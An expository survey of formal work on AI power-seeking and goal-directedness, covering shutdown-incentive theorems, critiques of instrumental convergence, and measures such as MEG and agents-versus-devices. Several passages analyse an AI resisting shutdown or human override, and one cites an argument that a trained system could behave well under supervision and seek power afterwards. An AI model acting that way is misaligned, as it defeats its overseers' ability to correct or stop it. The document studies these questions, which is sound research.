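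Designers also usually reward features, such as whether a room is clean, rather than giving each state a separate reward. Suppose the only feature that matters is whether the robot is on. The kitchen and the garden must then have the same reward, so most permutations of three different rewards are unavailable. We can only swap the values of "on" and "off", which gives one goal that favors being on and one that favors being off. Turner and Tadepalli's stronger theorem applies only when the permuted goals are among those under consideration.

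In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that an agent, Sia, has random desires, and finds three biases in her choices. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose what gives her more choices later. The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow argues that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to promote her own survival or acquire resources.

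The answers differ partly because Sia can care about what happens without her. In an online discussion, Gallow explains that Sia can achieve her goals even if she isn't around, and can want never to have existed. Wanting to keep her desires is also different from wanting to survive, since dying wouldn't change them.

Splitting our robot's shutdown into two outcomes, "off in the kitchen" and "off in the garden", shows how this affects the count. If the robot can choose where to shut down, each branch has two outcomes and wins in 12 of the 24 assignments of four different rewards. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides where it shuts down, and the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Staying on now wins in 16 assignments, shutdown wins in 4, and the two tie in 4. Staying on has the advantage because the robot can then choose its outcome, so it matters whether a real machine would have less control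 over its goals after shutdown.

Critics replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, so they can't show that such actions aren't useful. Another objection is that Sia's desires are unrealistic. In the models, how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes a very similar one, whereas people who want a clean kitchen usually want it whatever the color of the walls. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to counting permutations.

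Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. The second is that agents will pursue those things. Disabling its off switch might help a robot make tea, but a robot that also cares about its owner's wishes may leave the switch alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the second claim is much harder to demonstrate, because agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. This is a strong objection to inferring that agents will do something just because it would be useful to them. The theorem avoids the objection by treating the reward function as everything the agent cares about, but then we need to know how all those concerns combine before we can say what the agent will do.

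### Goals that fit the training record

A trained agent's goals aren't random, but training may not determine all of them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that a trained agent has one of the goals that fit its training rewards, then analyzes what the agent would do when it faces shutdown in a new situation.

Suppose our robot trained only in a workshop and never encountered the kitchen, the garden or its own shutdown. All six assignments then fit its training equally well, and four of them favor staying on. If training taught it that shutdown has a reward of 10, only two assignments fit, and both favor shutdown. The argument therefore depends on whether the value of shutdown can be changed without contradicting anything from training. Developers could weaken the argument by including shutdown in the training, but the robot might still have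 learned to value something else that merely accompanied shutdown there.

The proof also counts the reward for shutdown only once, while the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. If each reward counts for 90% of the previous one, a reward of 5 at every step is worth 50 in total, compared with 10 for shutting down. Staying on is then better under all six assignments. Turner and colleagues instead treat shutdown as a state that gives its reward at every step forever, which is why shutdown was better under two of the six. Neither description is obviously right for a real machine, because the answer depends on how the machine values being off.

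Turner later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment, arguing that a reward during training changes a system's internal workings and doesn't necessarily become its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits may end up liking its walks. Turner and Tadepalli note this reservation in their own paper and say they use "reward function" loosely for whatever goals a trained agent has. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan. One commenter defended the original approach because developers often use algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy in the long run, so it is worth knowing what that policy does. Both points can be true, but we would have to study a particular trained system to learn whether it plans with internally represented goals, and which ones.

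Training could also make power-seeking more likely than a count of goals suggests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with harmful long-term goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The high rewards it received would reinforce those goals, and it could seek power more openly after training. This argument relies on a causal claim about training, so experiments could count for or against it. The argument doesn't follow from the permutation theorem, which would still be true if training reliably removed such goals.

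### Ranking options by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for many goals has some truth but may not help much with prediction. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a politician might choose between running a ministry of health and a ministry of defense. Each gives control over things the other doesn't, and the number of possible outcomes we count for each depends on how finely we describe hospitals and armies.

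Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. To see why, suppose that staying on lets our robot reach the kitchen or the garden, and also lets it shut down later. Staying on is then at least as good as shutting down immediately under all six assignments, as long as the delay doesn't make any outcome worse. We no longer need to know which goals are likely, because staying on includes everything that shutting down offers. In practice, one option rarely includes everything another offers, since gaining power usually takes time and can fail, and an agent that dislikes conflict may think the attempt isn't worth it.

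*The Veto Variable* (2026) also tries to avoid assuming how likely each goal is. It argues from premises about persistence that the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage to an agent, whatever its goal. But any such premises have to exclude the two assignments in which our robot does best by shutting down, because a human who switches that robot off helps it achieve its goal. The paper accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. If the robot expects to lose more by resisting an override than by being switched off, it will let the human go ahead.

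## Measures that separate agents from rocks, thermostats and random policies

Some researchers have tried to define agency so that certain systems don't count as agents. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. In his view, we are justified in treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do. If we make up a utility function after watching a rock, it will fit the rock's behavior perfectly, but it hasn't helped us predict anything.

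### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A device description is a rule that gives the system's output for each input. An agent description gives a function that the system optimizes, and we have to work out the outputs from that. Each description gets an initial weight, and in the general theory shorter descriptions get more. Agents and devices as a whole start out equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

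probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the weighted agent descriptions give to the observed behavior, and *D* is the probability that the weighted device descriptions give to it.

Some of Dennett's examples show when it is simpler to describe something by its goals. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A device description of this network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

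Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the agent descriptions, the object heads for one of the balloons and takes a best step toward it with some fixed probability. In the device descriptions, each move depends only on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of previous move and cell contents, and four possible moves for each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic rules.

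| What the object does | Probability of device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Two of these results depend heavily on which descriptions the method considers. For the object that changes direction, the method used agent descriptions that allow a change of goal. Without those, the device descriptions would have been favored by a factor of about a trillion.

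The method classifies the random walk as a device only because it allows just two explanations, device or agent, and both fit poorly. If each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4, the recorded walk is about 20 times as likely as under the device descriptions and about 240 times as likely as under the agent descriptions.

A small calculation shows how much the choice of descriptions matters. Suppose the object has just moved right and moves right ten more times along an empty corridor, and that this is the only best route to the red balloon and leads away from the other three goals. The four goals are equally likely, and so are all error rates. The agent descriptions give this behavior a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. Under the device descriptions, what the object does in this situation has to be inferred from its moves, and the behavior has a probability of 1/286. The probability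 that the object is an agent is therefore 87%. But if our only device descriptions were "keep going up", "keep going down", "keep going left" and "keep going right", with the same treatment of errors, they would also give 1/44, and the probability that the object is an agent would be 50%.

For a general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider all computable devices, weighted by length. One of these devices contains a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. If that program takes 1,000 bits, an agent description can never be more than about 1,000 bits shorter than the shortest device description. We can also describe any device as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. Which description is shorter may therefore depend on the fixed number of bits needed to convert one into the other. That number depends on the programming language, as AIXI's score does.

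One proposal is to use a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time. But this prior doesn't penalize an agent description for the time its planning takes, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the proposal counts the length of a goal twice. This may well give sensible results, but counting it one and a half times would move the boundary between agents and devices.

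### How much a goal helps with prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a device, using a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse smells where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time.

To predict the mouse's choices, we assume that it gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it. We don't want to assume that it is perfectly competent, so for each level of success we use the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this means that

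predicted probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. MEG is then the highest value, over all β, of

the average of Σ [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of available actions)],

where the sum covers all the system's decisions. For our mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 80% for the right direction. The score is

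0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that goes left or right with equal probability scores 0, because no prediction can do better on average than the true probabilities, which here are the same as chance.

The score measures evidence. A thermostat that responds correctly 20 times in a row scores 20 × 0.693 ≈ 13.9, and e^13.9 is roughly the 1,048,576 to 1 odds we calculated earlier against a coin-tossing device. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

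A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

### Which variables may the goal depend on?

We can apply MEG to the one-bit thermostat if cold and warm readings are equally common. The score depends on which variables the utility function can include. "Comfort" here means heating when it's cold and staying off when it's warm.

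| Policy | Utility depends on comfort | Utility depends on the output | Utility depends on input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reversed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always heat | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always off | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every policy without randomness gets the maximum, for the same reason that a rock maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say that this happens whenever we measure goal-directedness toward a system's own actions and allow a rich enough class of utility functions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful. They suggest leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

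The remedy can give a misleadingly low score to a system that pursues something we didn't think to measure. The remedy also doesn't exclude every random policy. A policy that heats 80% of the time, whatever the temperature, scores 0 for comfort but 0.19 for output.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts at one end of the top row and has to reach the other end, while wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff between the two. They first calculated the score using the true reward function, then searched for the utility function over states that gave the highest score. For policies that behave optimally except for some random actions, both scores fell as the share of random actions rose. At 10% random actions, the score was 2.4 with the true reward function and 26.1 with the highest-scoring utility function. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9,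 and at 90% both were below 0.1.

The gap at 10% is probably large because of the kind of mistakes these policies make. MEG's model assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but when these policies err, they are as likely to step toward the cliff as in any other direction. If we can choose the utility function, we can choose one that penalizes the cliff less.

In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal and measured the optimal policy each time.

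| Squares in the goal | True reward function | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly falls as the task gets easier, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The second stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like pursuing a narrower, harder goal. With one goal square, the search's result scored lower than the true reward function, so the search evidently missed the best answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound.

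In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use two imagined cases to raise difficulties. One is a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so its best possible behavior is the same as random behavior. The other is a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG handles both cases by giving a score of 0, because nothing the system does affects its utility and so the only prediction is pure chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the maximum, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. That seems harmless if we read the score as an amount of evidence.

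The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can separate these goals only by changing the situation, for instance by moving the cheese to another grid, and there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested.

In another example, two mice watch each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best choice depends on how it expects the other to decide. The time the usual methods take to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

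Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But once we fix the model, how well it fits is an objective fact, like how closely a circle fits a planet's orbit.

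### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize the comparison of agents with devices. When only a few behaviors are possible, a short description saves little. Two bits are enough to specify any of the one-bit thermostat's four policies, and a goal is unlikely to take fewer. They also object that the comparison considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, the comparison could misclassify it as an agent that wants to stop the water.

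Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change its behavior if the pipe were wider and the rock blocked less of it.

In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of finding the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gives it 30%. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will choose left. It should also choose left if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. To let the mouse find out about such changes, we can repeat the experiment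 many times and observe its behavior after it has stopped learning.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

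They consider this an important insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But the verdict then depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If a plumber picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together also count as an agent.

We can count what the definition excludes for a one-bit thermostat with two possible heaters, a normal one and one that cools. A system can follow any of four policies with each heater, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Four of these use the same policy with both heaters, so the definition excludes them. The other 12 adapt, but only one keeps the room comfortable with both heaters. To learn whether a system adapts for the sake of comfort, we also have to check how it adapts.

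MacDermott and colleagues found a problem that the relabeling check would expose. The formal version of the definition distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, but it gives no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. MEG doesn't need to distinguish the two kinds of variables.

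However, MEG works poorly in new situations. Two policies that differ only in their first action may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help separate a system's real goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behavior. This seems worth the effort whenever an experimenter can change what a system's actions do.

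### Accepting thermostats on purpose

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) don't try to exclude thermostats. People have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents, but McGregor and colleagues argue that even if thermostats aren't, a theory should explain in what sense they behave as if they were, which the paper calls "as-if" agency.

In one formal account, a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist makes up an environment that the system "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success. If the system's policy gives the highest possible chance that success happens at least once in that environment, the theorist may attribute that belief and that goal to the system. This environment needn't resemble the real one. The theorist looks only at outward behavior, whereas Biehl and Virgo assign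 beliefs to a machine's internal states.

The attributed beliefs are updated on the unusual assumption that the goal hasn't been reached yet. Suppose someone has sent a message that has a 90% chance of having arrived, and can now send one more. The second message matters only if the first got lost, so the best policy is to choose it as if the first had certainly failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always attribute beliefs that follow Bayes' rule with this extra assumption, provided the system's memory and other abilities have no limits.

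They also prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we can interpret a coin-tossing device as believing that its actions make no difference. A stronger condition requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one for some goal and environment. A policy meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single deviation makes success impossible, similar to the threat that keeps AIXI inactive. A random policy can be one of the optimal policies but never the only one, as with Markov rewards. The possible policies for the one-bit thermostat form a square, and only the four corners meet the condition.

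A random policy can be the only optimal one for a system with no memory. Suppose a driver has to pass one exit and take the next, but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy does as well.

McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem", because it suggests that no feature of behavior alone marks a system as an agent. They see this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that attempts to tell agents from non-agents by observation assume we already have well-defined classes of each.

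The challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute the approach. Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal from a weighted list predicts behavior better than a rule does, and "the agent believes it must do exactly what it does" would have a very small weight. McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that explaining a real system this way is ever useful. They admit that their theory doesn't yet provide a way to rank attributions, and suspect that the answer involves limited abilities.

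### How the measures judge the four test systems

An asterisk in the table marks a verdict inferred from a definition. The others come from the works that propose or discuss the measures.

| Measure | Rock | Thermostat | Lookup table | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | device | borderline | same as the system it copies* | device, with probability 0.92 |
| MEG, for a goal such as comfort | 0* | above 0* | same as the system it copies* | 0 |
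| Adapts when its actions have different effects | no | no alone, yes with its designers | same as the system it copies* | no* |
| As-if agency | yes* | yes | yes* | yes, but it is never the only optimal policy |

None of these measures rules out a system just for being a lookup table, because none depends on the system's internal workings. For example, a table that copies a mouse's behavior adapts to slippery ice if it has entries for enough past trials.

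The rock scores 0 on MEG because it has only one available action. If we describe it instead as a system that could roll away at any time but always stays, it gets the maximum score for the goal of being where it is.

### Simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite

Preferring shorter descriptions is a natural way to rule out made-up goals, but it may not identify the right ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an observer who knows a person's entire policy and tries to infer what that person wants. Because people make mistakes, the observer has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns the reward function into actions.

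We can't learn anything about the reward function from the policy alone. Suppose a one-bit thermostat has one of two reward functions, one for comfort and one for discomfort. A planner picks one of the thermostat's four policies for each reward function, so there are 16 planners and 32 pairs of planner and reward function. Eight pairs produce each policy, four with each reward function. Observing the policy therefore rules out 24 pairs but neither reward function.

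We might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that explain any policy and are almost as simple as the policy itself:

- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward reversed.

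Suppose the shortest program for someone's behavior is a million bits long. A pair that produces the behavior can't be much shorter, because it is itself almost a program for that behavior. These three pairs are only slightly longer than a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is considerably longer, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, which the other three don't do.

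Even if we rule out these three pairs, any reasonable pair has an opposite that is about as simple. Suppose a beginner plays chess badly. We would normally say the beginner wants to win but isn't very good at it. Someone who wants to lose, and is bad at losing in exactly the corresponding way, would make the same moves. An assistant that chose the second explanation would help the beginner lose.

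Like AIXI's score, these results depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann state them only for "reasonable" languages.

One critic objects that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where physicists still trust it. We could split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws in equally silly ways, for example by starting with nothing and adding a law that lists everything that ever happens. The critic also doubts that the reasonable pair is more complicated than the three silly ones, because people's goals and planning may be the simplest way to produce their behavior. In that case, the silly pairs would be slightly longer to describe, since we would have to build them from the reasonable one.

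The critic is right that nobody has shown the reasonable pair to be much longer. But this doesn't help rule out the opposite pair, which differs from the reasonable one by little more than two minus signs. A defender of the original argument adds that we need to split behavior into goals and planning to help people get what they want, though not just to predict their behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about planners or rewards that we can't get from observation. They suggest starting from the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. This would restore content to claims about what someone wants, but those claims would then depend on people's judgment as well as observed behavior.

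Their objection weakens claims about a system's goals more than the claim that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoid most of the problem by assuming that agents usually take the best action, but this assumption can be wrong for a system with systematic biases. MEG gives the normal and the reversed thermostat the same score, so using it doesn't require knowing which one has the goal of keeping the room comfortable.

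### Measuring language models

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two. It tests models on tasks that require them to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out a plan. It also uses subtasks to estimate each model's relevant abilities. A model is goal-directed to the extent that it uses those abilities toward the goal.

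Suppose a task has three steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time when we test it separately. If the steps are independent, we would expect the model to complete the whole task about 73% of the time. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, it may not be making full use of its abilities, but it may also have trouble combining the steps, which the separate tests don't measure. A rock has no relevant ability to use or leave unused, so we learn nothing about it from the comparison. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could deal with their example of a stone that craves cheese.

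Researchers can also ask a model what its goal is. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, gives language models a goal, such as reducing the emissions of a stock portfolio, and then exposes them to a competing one, such as making profits. At the end, it asks the models to state their goals and compares the answers with what they did. The comparison is useful because a stated goal is just another output, which even a lookup table can produce.

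In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combine behavioral evidence with evidence from inside the model. They had a language model navigate to a goal on a two-dimensional grid and compared its moves with optimal policies. Its performance depended on grid size and the number of obstacles, but changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect. Those changes are a helpful relabeling check, because a model that had only memorized certain grids would probably do worse when they looked different.

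Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are programs for reading particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes found a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. When the model reasoned before moving, its internal activity came to contain less information about the map and more about the next move. They conclude that behavior alone isn't enough to tell how an agent represents and pursues its goals.

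Recovering the model's internal map required nonlinear probes, so the probes may have done some of the computation, as the mapping does when a waterfall is interpreted as playing chess. A stronger test would be to change the goal's position on the internal map and see whether the model heads for the new position.
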